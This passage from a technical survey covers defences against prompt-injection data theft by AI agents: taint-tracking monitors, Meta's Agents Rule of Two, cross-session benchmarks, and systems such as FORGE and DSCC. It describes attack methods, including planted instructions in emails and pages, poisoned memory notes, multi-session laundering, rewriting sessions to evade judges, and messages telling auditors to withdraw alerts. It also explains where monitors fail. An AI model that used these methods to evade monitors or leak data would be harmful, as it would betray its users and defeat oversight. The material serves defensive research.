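A monitor that remembers the session can catch read-then-send chains, which puts them outside this harder class, because one trace contains both the private read and the later send. When the agent copies private text into a message, taint labels can follow the text, though they raise some false alarms. Detection is harder when the agent copies nothing and private data only influences a choice. The attack on Claude's page-fetching tool was partly of this kind, since the agent spelled out a user's name by following links that the attacker had supplied. A rule that treated every page fetch as a send could still have stopped it once private data was in the session, because the rule does not depend on the call's contents.

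Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrail designs, including the information-flow systems CaMeL and FIDES, and found none that compares sessions. They did not run the designs' code, and they credited each design with the strongest monitoring its published description supports. The strongest designs covered seven of the eight kinds of violation in Pandey and colleagues' classification, and all six missed the calendar kind. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), by other researchers, describes one such comparison, which tests whether one field stays the same across two runs of the same request.

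### Nine judges and the calendar pair

Pandey and colleagues used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find a test case. The solver ran two copies of a small model of the scheduling workflow side by side and looked for a pair of sessions that passed every local check but broke the purpose condition. The researchers call such a pair a witness, and the one they used has the same form as the calendar example.

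They made ten versions of the witness with different slots, reasons and wording, and gave each one to nine language models three times. In the main test, each model judged one action at a time and could block it. The table shows the number of runs, out of 30, in which the model blocked at least one action or, in the last row, flagged the pair.

| What the judge received | Result, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
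| The witness, one action at a time | Eight judges: 0. Kimi-K2.6: 3 |
| A harmless pair with the same slot in both sessions, one action at a time | Seven judges: 0. DeepSeek V4 Pro: 2. Kimi-K2.6: 1 |
| An injected instruction to forward data to an outsider | All nine judges: 30 |
| Both sessions of the witness together | Eight judges: 30. Llama-4-Maverick: 17 |

Kimi's three blocks are weak evidence of detection, because it also blocked a harmless pair once and never received the second session when judging single actions. The results on the forwarded data show that the judges did not approve everything. Per-call judges are useful against careless attackers because they can stop a send that looks wrong by itself.

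Given the theorem, nobody should expect a judge to find the leak from one session. The last row is more informative, because the same models found the leak once they had both sessions. Llama-4-Maverick's score of 17 of 30 shows that a judge with all the evidence can still miss the violation. Pandey and colleagues report no results for auditors that received both sessions of a harmless pair, so a high detection rate might come with a high rate of false alarms. The sample also has fewer distinct scenarios than its total suggests, because the three repetitions only measure how stable the answers are.

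They repeated the demonstration in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. For each action, the guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, data origin and consent. It allowed all three actions in both sessions, although the assistant offered slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other. A program that compared the two sessions flagged the difference.

### Disclosures that add up

In another experiment, Pandey and colleagues ran live agents on a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable alone, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to share. Like read-then-send, this violation occurs within a single session, but detecting it requires keeping a running total instead of one bit.

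The first agent used Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and ran 60 times under each of three conditions. With no guard, it disclosed too much in 22 runs. With an intent guard, which compared each action with the stated purpose, it did so in 20, a difference well within chance. With a cumulative guard, which blocked an action once the total passed the limit, it did so in none. The cumulative guard also blocked nothing in 120 control runs, 60 on a benign task and 60 on a version of the task with a clean intent.

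The zero is unsurprising because the guard enforces the same limit that defines the failure. Pandey and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the guard works as designed. The intent guard's result is more useful to a designer because it shows that a sensible check on every action can still achieve almost nothing when only the total breaks the limit.

A second agent, built on Gemma-4, never disclosed too much under any condition. The per-call check had the same weakness for both agents, but only the first agent's calls exposed it. An operator who tested only the Gemma agent could easily have concluded that the intent guard was sufficient.

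Pandey and colleagues tested whether a live agent leaks information through its choice of slots. They ran a scheduling audit of 80 episodes on Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping the free and busy slots fixed and changing only the hidden reason. Their first analysis found a statistically significant signal. When they read the raw output, they saw that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions, and that their software had been counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ. After correcting the error, they found no leaks, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence for this model on this task. A per-call guard that never raised a false alarm would have flagged nothing even if the agent had been leaking.

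## Meta's Agents Rule of Two: no more than two of three properties in a session

A one-bit monitor controls whether the agent may still send anything during a session. A developer can also prevent theft earlier, by never giving the agent everything a theft requires. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, makes this a design rule. The name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes a 2019 guideline under which Chromium's programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

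### The three properties

Meta's rule concerns three properties that an agent can have within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot split it by starting a new session with a fresh context window, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

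The rule counts an agent's capabilities, whether or not it uses them. An agent with an email tool has property C from the start of the session, while the one-bit monitor would let it send email until it read something private. Meta lets an agent exchange one property for another partway through a session, for example by disabling communication before the agent opens internal systems.

C is broader than the trifecta's third capability, which covers only communication that could carry data out. An agent that can delete files or change production settings, but can't send data out, has C but lacks the trifecta's third capability. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the inclusion of such actions because the trifecta describes only data theft, and a hijacked agent can do worse. B is also broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it includes sensitive systems as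 well as private data.

The broader C also covers agents that have no obvious way to leak anything. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and the user's inbox but can only sort messages into folders has all three of Meta's properties, so it needs supervision. If hijacked, it could hide a bank's fraud warning.

The agent in the Pac-Man demonstration also had all three properties. GitHub's later lockdown mode would have removed property A, a token limited to one repository would have removed B, and a read-only set of tools would have removed C.

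### An email assistant in three configurations

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. An attacker sends the user a spam email that instructs the assistant to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them using its tool for sending new mail. The attack works only if the spam reaches the model and the assistant can both read the inbox and send the message. Meta names each safer configuration after the two properties it keeps.

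| Configuration | Restriction | Where the attack stops | What the user loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC | The assistant reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | The planted text never enters the context | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
| AC | The assistant has no sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment | It may obey the planted text, but it has nothing worth stealing | Any use of the assistant on the real inbox |
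| AB | The assistant sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It may gather the mail, but it cannot deliver it to the attacker | Unattended replies to anyone new |

With only AC, the system is hardly an email assistant, so the practical choice is between BC and AB. Most people would probably prefer AB, because they cannot choose who writes to them but can approve replies before the assistant sends them.

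Neither configuration completely removes the property it is meant to exclude. In BC, a friend may forward a stranger's message, or an attacker may take over the friend's account. In AB, the assistant can still send harmful messages to people on the list of trusted recipients. Meta gives the example of a hijacked assistant sending phishing messages to the target's friends. Those friends are likely to be on the list, so only a check of the draft would stop that attack.

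Even emails to the user's own address can leak data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* include a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent email the user's inbox without approval. The messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, so opening one sent a request to an outside server. The request could include a download link for a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, and the link worked without a login. A developer who considered these messages internal would have counted only two of the three properties, although the agent had all three.

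Meta's other examples leave similar judgements to the developer. A travel assistant in the AB configuration asks a person to confirm every booking and visits only web addresses that trusted sources have returned. The protection this gives depends heavily on which sources count as trusted. In Paul's attack, Claude's page-fetching tool followed links on the attacker's own page. A browsing assistant in the AC configuration runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with none of the user's logins. It still receives the user's prompt, which may be private, and Meta recommends telling users how the assistant might share their data.

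### Harm with only two properties

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Two days after publication, Willison objected to this label for A and C, because an agent that can read untrusted text and change things can do damage without access to private data. He regretted that an exception for this pair would complicate the rule.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without B may write and communicate freely only where it can't harm anything important to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

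Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes B much harder to assess, because a developer now has to know everything the agent's actions could affect. Cline's agent for sorting GitHub issues looks like an AC agent, since sorting bug reports requires no secrets. But according to Khan, its shell could be used to reach the company's publishing credentials, so by Ayzenberg's definition it had B from the start.

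Classifying actions instead of whole agents can make the judgement easier. *Lethal Bifecta*, a set of notes on a talk by Bullen, describes human review of sensitive actions as the main protection against the two-property case. As a rule of thumb, Bullen counts production writes, broad communications and sent messages as sensitive. According to the notes, such a review would miss a quiet web request to an attacker's server, while a control on outgoing traffic would miss a destructive write to the company's own database. An operator worried about both theft and sabotage therefore needs both human review and a control on outgoing traffic.

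Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher who contributes to the software security organisation OWASP, raised a broader objection in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) quotes him as saying that research has already shown attacks working "with only two of the properties present". The article identifies no study, so the claim is hard to assess, but it is plainly true of sabotage if B means only private data, as in Willison's example. Meta also says that its rule does not cover lesser consequences of injection, such as a misleading answer to the user, which an attacker can cause without B or C.

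The claim is less plausible for data theft. An outsider who steals data through an agent needs a way to influence the agent, data to take and a way to receive that data. If data is stolen from an agent that supposedly had two properties, someone probably miscounted the properties, as with the emails to the user's own inbox. Fogel also said that in some attacks the agent's own output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox. An agent that can rewrite its own restrictions may start a session with two properties and end it with three.

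Fogel still considers the rule a helpful way to limit damage, and Willison called it the best practical advice available while no defence against injection is reliable. The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. If a session really lacks one of the three properties, an attacker can't restore it by planting cleverer text.

### Human approval as a fallback

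When an agent needs all three properties, the rule relies on supervision, and Meta concedes that this can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. In Anthropic's experiment, the 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands by about half a percentage point.

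The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not working on their own projects. People might take more care with their own files. But in real work, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties only with approval, so turning approval off leaves an agent with all three and no supervision.

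People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently, so the difference is weak evidence that they would catch attacks. It still suggests that people should be asked to approve something they can understand as a whole. An email draft with its recipient and full text is easier to understand that way than a single shell command that comes after dozens of others. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often would probably not be enough.

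Meta's wording also allows validation by something other than a person, and the company is researching "oversight agents" for tasks where a human check is disruptive or ineffective. Going by Anthropic's figures, a classifier would be much better than a tired user, but it would bring back the problem the rule was meant to avoid, because the supervisor would again be a model that an attacker can try to fool. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, and nobody had designed them to get past the classifier. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but notes that it still let 11% of the commands through.

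### What survives a fresh context window

The alternative to supervision is to start a new session, which discards the context along with the planted instructions and private data in it. But many agents also keep notes, memory entries and files, which remain afterward.

An assistant might research suppliers on the web in one session and handle the user's invoices in the next. The first session is AC and the second is BC, so each follows the rule. In the first session, the assistant reads a web page containing an instruction to remember that a copy of every invoice must be sent to a certain address, and it saves this as a note. In the second session, it reads the note, takes it for an established procedure, and emails the invoices to the attacker. The note is the only content derived from the web in the second session's context, and the assistant wrote it itself.

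A secret can pass between sessions the same way. In an AB session, a planted instruction gets the assistant to copy a password into a file named like a weekly digest. A later AC session, which can read the digests but nothing marked private, publishes the file. A one-bit monitor would not stop this, because its bit resets to 0 when the second session begins, and that session never reads anything marked private.

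*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, describes the first kind of persistence in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. An attacker's instructions can get OpenClaw to modify its memory files, `SOUL.md` and `MEMORY.md`, so that the malicious behaviour survives restarts. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) calls the second kind semantic laundering. A secret enters one session from a configuration file, reappears in another as neutral prose in a digest, and leaves in a third as an attachment to a status update. Besides memory files, the paper lists database rows, scheduler queues and environment variables (settings that one program leaves for the next) as possible carriers.

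Whether Meta's rule already forbids these chains depends on what counts as changing state. An annotated copy of Meta's post on a security blog, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the question of whether C includes the agent's internal state, which the rule's wording does not settle. If saving a note counts, the AB session that wrote the password into a digest had all three properties and needed supervision. But any assistant with a memory would then also need supervision whenever it read both private data and strangers' text.

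The invoice chain is harder to exclude this way, because an AC session may change state. Ayzenberg's reply suggests that an agent without B may write only to systems that don't matter, which would rule out a memory that a more privileged session will later rely on. On this reading, the research session could keep a scratch file, but the invoice session would have to ignore it or treat it as untrusted input.

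Two sessions that can write to the same place should count as one session unless something checks what passes between them. A person could review the notes, but going by Anthropic's results, that is a weak check when there are many notes. The program could also accept only a fixed form, such as a supplier's name and price, which leaves little room for an instruction. Labels stored with the files could also show where each note came from when the next session reads it.

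### A benchmark of attacks spread over several sessions

An operator who cannot prevent such chains can still try to detect them by reading several sessions together. Azarafrooz built a benchmark, CSTM-Bench, to test this approach. It has 26 attack scenarios, each of a different type, and 28 harmless ones. Each scenario gives the agent a role with written prohibitions. For example, a data-processing agent must not send data to outside systems.

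The scenario for stealing a configuration file takes six attack sessions. In the first two, the supposed engineer asks what data sources are available and how the configuration files work. In later sessions, the agent reads a database configuration, summarises it, and encodes the summary as a string of letters and digits. In the last, it sends the string to an outside address. The attack sessions are scattered among about twenty ordinary ones. Half of the harmless scenarios also look suspicious, for instance because one more approval request follows a long run of routine approvals.

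Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The per-session judge reads one session at a time and flags the scenario if any session violates the agent's role.
- The full-log reader receives the users' messages from every session in order and gives one verdict.
- The buffer reader receives at most 50 messages, chosen from all sessions by how surprising they are.

In the first version of the benchmark the per-session judge flagged all 26 attacks, so there was nothing left for a wider view to find. Azarafrooz then had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the sessions that the judge had flagged. The rewriter could change the wording of a user's messages but had to keep the concrete details, such as file paths, addresses and tool names. It received the judge's criticism after each failure and had up to six attempts per session. It disguised 90 of 113 sessions, typically by presenting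 the request as authorised testing or scheduled work. Afterwards the judge found nothing wrong with any single session in 12 of the 26 attacks. (Two passages of the paper give this number as 14, but the abstract and the scenario-by-scenario results give 12.)

| Detector | Attacks caught before rewriting | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms, ordinary scenarios | False alarms, suspicious-looking scenarios |
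| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full-log reader recovered 5 of the 12 attacks that the per-session judge now missed. One of them controls an agent through commands left in its persistent memory, and another gathers credentials over several sessions. Azarafrooz argues that in these cases the preserved details appear in several sessions and still form a pattern when read together. Because there are only 12 cases, the recovery rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 68%.

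The full-log reader also missed 6 attacks that the per-session judge caught, including the laundering scenario. The logs filled at most 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space does not explain the misses. Azarafrooz attributes them to dilution, in which a few bad sessions look like minor irregularities in a long record of authorised work. The two detectors together caught 19 attacks, but an operator who ran both would also get false alarms from both.

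On its own, the buffer reader caught 19 attacks. Most of its advantage over the full-log reader came from the 14 attacks that were still visible in a single session, of which it caught 13 and the full-log reader caught 8. Of the other 12, it caught 6 and the full-log reader caught 5. Its 6 included a memory-poisoning chain that both other detectors missed. The buffer reader seems to help here mainly by avoiding dilution, and much of the problem of connecting harmless-looking sessions remains. There were five attacks that none of the three detectors caught.

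A detector that reads every session is also a new target for the attacker. Some of the benchmark's attacks consist of messages that are harmless one at a time but form an instruction to the auditor when a program joins them into one log. In others, the attacker uses a final session to claim that everything before it was an authorised drill and to ask the auditor to withdraw the alert. The benchmark counts obeying this request as a missed attack.

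Azarafrooz describes the results as directional because the samples are small and every model used is a version of Claude. The rewriter also targeted only the per-session judge, so an attacker who practised on the buffer reader might lower that reader's score too.

The benchmark's attacker is the person typing the requests, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Azarafrooz recounts that the campaign's operators persuaded an agent over many sessions that it was doing authorised security testing. The benchmark fits the read-then-send chain less well, because there the user is honest and the instructions arrive in tool results. None of the three detectors received tool results or a record of tool calls, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a monitor would do if it kept the private read on record until the agent tried to send data in a later session.

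## Closing egress once the session is tainted: how the rule works and what it costs

The one-bit monitor introduced with the two-call proof blocks every send after a private read, even when no outsider has influenced the session. Adding a second bit for untrusted content reduces these false alarms. The monitor still closes egress based only on what the session already contains, not on recognising an attack.

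### Two bits that only switch on

Let the bit U record whether the session has received untrusted content, and the bit P whether it has received private data. Both are off at the start. Once on, a bit stays on until the session ends, because the text that turned it on remains in the context the model uses to choose later calls. The session therefore has four possible states and changes state at most twice.

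The monitor checks each call before it runs and updates the bits afterwards:

```
U = off                  # untrusted content in the session
P = off                  # private data in the session

before a call runs:
    if the call is egress and closed(U, P):
        block it

after it runs, before the model receives the result:
    if the result is untrusted:  U = on
    if the result is private:    P = on
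```

The function `closed` determines when egress is shut. It has three useful versions:

```
U rule:         closed(U, P) = U
P rule:         closed(U, P) = P
U-and-P rule:   closed(U, P) = U and P
```

The P rule is the same as the one-bit monitor. The table shows how all three rules handle four short sessions. For now, opening a web page counts as a read that sends nothing out.

| Session | Could an outsider direct a theft? | U rule | P rule | U-and-P rule |
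| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web page, private file, send | Yes | Blocks the send | Blocks the send | Blocks the send |
| Private file, send, web page | No: the send comes before the page | Allows it | Blocks a harmless send | Allows it |
| Private file, web page, send | Yes | Blocks the send | Blocks the send | Blocks the send |
| Web page, send | No: the session has nothing private to send | Blocks a harmless send | Allows it | Allows it |

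The U-and-P rule blocks only the two sessions in which theft is possible, regardless of the order of the reads. But it can block honest work in those sessions. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find a conference's submission address on its website, open a draft paper and send it there. The agent reads a web page, reads a private file and then sends it, exactly as in a theft, so the rule's two bits cannot distinguish this task from a theft.

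The stricter rules have advantages that the table does not show. The U-and-P rule needs both labels to be right, so a mistake in either one lets a theft through. If the labels miss 5% of untrusted sources and, independently, 5% of private ones, the P rule fails in 5% of thefts with one source of each kind, and the U-and-P rule in 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that private data can escape without an attacker, when an agent reads a secret during ordinary work and then includes it in a message. The P rule would stop that message, but the U-and-P rule would let it through if the session had read nothing untrusted.

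The U rule suits an agent whose context contains the user's private notes from the start. P is then always on, so the U rule and the U-and-P rule are identical.

Opening a web page is also egress, so the P rule would stop the sequence "private file, web page, send" at the web page. The U-and-P rule allows that first page, since no stranger's text has yet influenced the choice of address, but it blocks every page after it. That block would have stopped Paul's attack on Claude's page-fetching tool. It also limits an agent that has read a private file to one web page for the rest of the session, which rules out most research.

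Many companies' existing policy engines have nowhere to store the two bits, because they decide each request independently. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the ban on sending after a confidential read as an example of a decision these engines cannot make on their own, and argues against passing them the session's history as extra input. That objection seems stronger for a long history than for two bits, which the agent's program could attach to every request.

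### Older rules of the same kind

The P bit is a simple high-water mark, a label that rises to the level of the most sensitive data a session has handled and never falls. The ban on sending resembles the "no write down" rule in the Bell-LaPadula model of 1973, which dealt with documents at several levels of secrecy. In that model, a program may read only at or below its own clearance ("no read up") and write only at or above it ("no write down"), so a program cleared for secrets cannot copy one into a public file. Bell-LaPadula covers only secrecy, so it has no equivalent of the U bit.

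In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described the Chinese Wall policy for consultancies whose clients compete. A consultant may start with any client's files, but once she opens one bank's files, she may not open those of a competing bank. She may still open an oil company's files. Her permissions depend on what she has already read, as an agent's do under the two-bit rule. Invariant Labs' one-repository rule is close to a Chinese Wall in which every repository competes with every other.

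### Meta's one-way switch

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* allows an agent to switch from web browsing to internal systems, which fits the two-bit scheme. The agent starts with U on and P off, and its program closes egress before P can turn on, slightly earlier than the U-and-P rule requires. A theft fails either way, but removing the send tool in advance lets the model plan without it instead of failing halfway through a task. The switch is one-way because restoring communication would leave the session with all three properties.

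Meta's third property also includes changing state, so a strict version of the switch would disable writes to important systems as well as messages. Meta describes the attack as a chain from untrusted input to private data to communication. If the switch required that exact order, it would miss a session in which the agent reads the private file before the untrusted web page, even though the theft works just as well.

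A static version of the rule sets the agent's permissions before it starts. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a system that predicts which permissions a task needs and then removes forbidden combinations. Noyan's fictional example company forbids combining database access with external email or web requests, so the system removes the external channel when a task appears to need both. Noyan has not yet tested the complete system and calls such bans "deterministic but coarse". For example, if a customer asked about an order, the agent could look up the order but not email the answer, even if it had read nothing written by a stranger.

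### A monitor built on what each call depends on

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, implemented the U-and-P rule in a monitor called FORGE. FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow to every later event that may depend on it. The operator writes the policy in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. In simplified form, the rule against theft is:

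```
Deny(a)       if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

Tainted(e)    if UntrustedInput(e)
Tainted(e)    if DependsOn(e, d) and Tainted(d)

HasSecret(e)  if SensitiveInput(e)
HasSecret(e)  if DependsOn(e, d) and HasSecret(d)
```

The definitions of `Tainted` and `HasSecret` are recursive, so each label passes along any number of arrows. If an email depends on a message that depended on a stranger's document, the email is tainted too.

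For a single agent, this graph gives the same answers as two bits would. FORGE cannot determine which earlier messages influenced the model, so it treats each new message as depending on the whole history the model received. Once a tainted result enters that history, every later call inherits the label. The graph is more useful when several agents work side by side, because an agent that never received the tainted message, directly or through another agent, remains clean.

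Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The agent had an email tool and files at four levels of secrecy. The user asked it to email a summary of an outside company's conflicts of interest. The company's document ended with a fake system update, which claimed that a compliance audit required the agent to forward top-secret merger plans to an external auditor.

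When the only defence was a prompt forbidding exfiltration, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the U-and-P rule, it tried to send external email six times across five trials, and FORGE blocked all six attempts. A newer model might resist this injection without any monitor. The blocking should hold across models more reliably, because the rule does not depend on how the model responds to the injected text.

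Mean running time rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds per scenario. The checks probably account for little of this, since FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond on another benchmark. But after a blocked call, the agent receives an explanation and may try something else, which requires more calls to the model. The cost stayed below half a cent per scenario.

FORGE also completed a harmless task in all five trials, but this is weak evidence about over-blocking. The agent summarised an internal report and emailed it to an internal recipient. It read nothing untrusted and sent nothing outside, so the rule did not apply.

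The same experiment also tested Bell-LaPadula's rules, which use a fixed clearance instead of a bit that switches on during the session. An agent cleared for top-secret files could not email anyone with a lower clearance, whatever it had read, and FORGE blocked all nine of its attempts to send external email. An agent cleared only for secret files never saw the merger plans in its file listings, because FORGE rejected its requests to list files above its clearance. These rules also stopped every theft, but the two-bit rule allows external email until both bits are on.

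FORGE's guarantee holds only if every route by which data can leave passes through the monitor and the graph contains every relevant dependency. The graph can miss a dependency when a single operation starts several tasks at once, because FORGE might check a send before it has recorded the private read that influenced it. A two-bit monitor has the same problem if an agent submits a read and a send together and the program checks both before running either.

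### Checking the tools before the session starts

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes DSCC, a system that combines a check before the run with a monitor during it. (The lead author is Chris Schneider of Microsoft AI, not the Schneider of the security automaton.) DSCC gives each tool a policy that includes whether the tool can send data out and the highest level of data it handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted).

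Before a session starts, DSCC combines the policies of all the requested tools. The session takes the highest level among them:

*C* = max(*C*₀, *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ)

Here *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the tools' levels and *C*₀ is the level of the data the session begins with. DSCC rejects the whole set if *C* is Confidential or higher and any tool can send data out. Another check extends this to Internal data in the test catalogue. Adding a tool can only make the result stricter.

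Schneider and colleagues ran this check on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must also be cleared for the session's highest level. Taint mode drops that requirement. The counts below are for combinations of different policies, except in the last two rows, which are for combinations of individual tools.

| Combination | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
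| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of policies | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 51 of 120 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 535 of 560 (95.5%) | 339 of 560 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 704 of 992 (71.0%) | 322 of 992 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,499 of 4,960 (90.7%) | 2,350 of 4,960 (47.4%) |

In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs are blocked because their levels don't match. Taint mode permits pairs only within two groups of policies. One group has twelve policies for internal-only tools that handle non-public data, and the other has three policies for tools that handle public data and can send it out. Any two policies in the same group may work together, which gives 66 + 3 = 69 permitted pairs. The remaining policy, for sending email, cannot be paired with any other in either mode.

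These figures describe one catalogue, not a sample of users' tasks. Schneider and colleagues note that the clearance-mode rates depend on how the policies are distributed across the levels. Most of a company's work might need only permitted combinations, or its most common task might be blocked.

DSCC raises the session's level whenever the agent reads something more sensitive. It also keeps a separate flag for data that must not leave. If that flag is on and the agent tries to use an outward tool, DSCC blocks the call and ends the session. This is a version of the P rule, because DSCC does not record whether the agent has read untrusted content. Ending the session is harsher than FORGE's response, which lets the agent continue with other work, but it prevents a hijacked agent from trying another way to send the data out.

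Schneider and colleagues demonstrate the run-time phase on three invented sessions. In one, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employee salaries, which carry the flag. The query succeeds, but DSCC blocks a later cloud upload. In another, the agent queries a product catalogue, and DSCC allows it to post a summary to Slack because all the data is public.

However, the first phase should have rejected the tools in both sessions under the published rules, because the database tool is Confidential, and both Slack and the cloud service send data out. The examples therefore seem to show the run-time phase alone. With both phases active, the run-time phase would matter mainly when a tool returns data more sensitive than its policy declares.

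### Scoring sequences instead of closing egress

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) instead proposes recognising an attack from the pattern of calls. A proxy between an agent and its MCP servers would convert each call into 20 numbers for features such as the type of tool, the sensitivity of its arguments and the time since the previous call. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring unseen stages from a sequence of observations, would then assign the call to one of six stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to exfiltration. Five rules would check the last ten calls for suspicious progressions.

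The rule closest to the two-bit monitor matches a sensitive read followed within five calls by a network call carrying the same data. Narayan and colleagues walk through an attack like the Pac-Man one, in which the rule would block the pull request.

Narayan and colleagues worked through this and four other scenarios by hand, using illustrative values. They have not built the system or tested it on sessions labelled as attacks or ordinary work, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. They expect the rule for sensitive data crossing several servers, in particular, could flag legitimate business tasks.

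The five-call limit looks easy to exploit. A planted instruction could tell the agent to read six more files before sending anything, which would put the private read outside the limit. Another rule might still raise an alarm, but the P bit would stay on however many files the agent read. However, ChainWatch could warn about attacks that send no private data out, such as changing an agent's configuration to give an attacker control later. It would make more sense as an additional alarm than as a replacement for closing egress.

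### What the rule lets through

An attacker may be able to cause damage without egress. Suppose a comment in a shared spreadsheet tells an agent to replace a supplier's bank account number in the company's payment records. Reading the spreadsheet and the records switches on both bits, but the edit sends nothing out, so all three rules allow it. The company's next payment to that supplier then goes to the attacker. An operator could extend the ban to every call with serious consequences, but that would block much more ordinary work.

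False statements to the user also get through. Text on a product page might lead an agent to report that a competing product has been recalled. A user who acts on a false reply may do what the attacker wants without the agent making any suspicious tool call. In another of FORGE's experiments, the attacks that still succeeded after the monitor had blocked harmful calls involved the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check. Millstone and colleagues also exclude final replies from what their system protects.

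Labels can be wrong when they are first assigned. FORGE's experimental policy uses a file's path to decide whether the file is untrusted. If a colleague saves a supplier's PDF in a folder for internal documents, the policy treats the PDF as trusted, and U stays off. The U-and-P rule would then allow the agent to send out private data. The P rule would still block it, which is a good reason to prefer the P rule when staff regularly copy outside documents into internal folders.

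A system can also fail to recognize an outward channel. DSCC's catalogue classifies Bash, the tool for running shell commands, as internal-only, so taint mode lets an agent combine it with a tool that reads confidential files. But a shell command can upload a file unless something else blocks the network, and DSCC's run-time checks would not treat that command as a send. FORGE has a similar gap for programs that open a network connection without using a library it monitors. Even a correctly identified channel can leak data through an address the operator has allowed.

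Finally, a person or another program may send the data later. An agent working on a developer's computer might copy an access key into a configuration file. Writing the file is not egress, but the developer may publish the whole project the next morning. In one case study, Palumbo and colleagues made FORGE block a programming agent from publishing code until a scanner for secrets had passed every recent edit. This check would catch many keys if the agent published the code, but it would not run if the developer published it by hand. A private file carried into a later session creates the same problem, even if no person is involved.

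### Why an email assistant loses its send tool at once

To be useful, an email assistant must first read the inbox, which is both private and untrusted, so one call sets both bits. All three rules then block every outgoing message for the rest of the session. DSCC reaches the same result before the session starts, since its email policy cannot be combined with any other.

Other agents reach this state more slowly through label creep, in which labels tend to accumulate until nearly everything is restricted. If one read in five is private and, independently, one in five is untrusted, both bits are on after five reads in 45% of sessions and after ten reads in 80%. A long session will usually end with egress closed, even if every message the user wanted to send was harmless.

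Palumbo and colleagues measured the downside of such broad labels on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones five times each with a GPT-4o agent. One policy, from the information-flow system FIDES, blocked consequential calls whenever the agent's context contained untrusted text. Another, the provenance policy, checked whether the user had requested each action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In every row below, the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

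| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Only the tools selected for the user's request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy, enforced by FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy, enforced by FORGE | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

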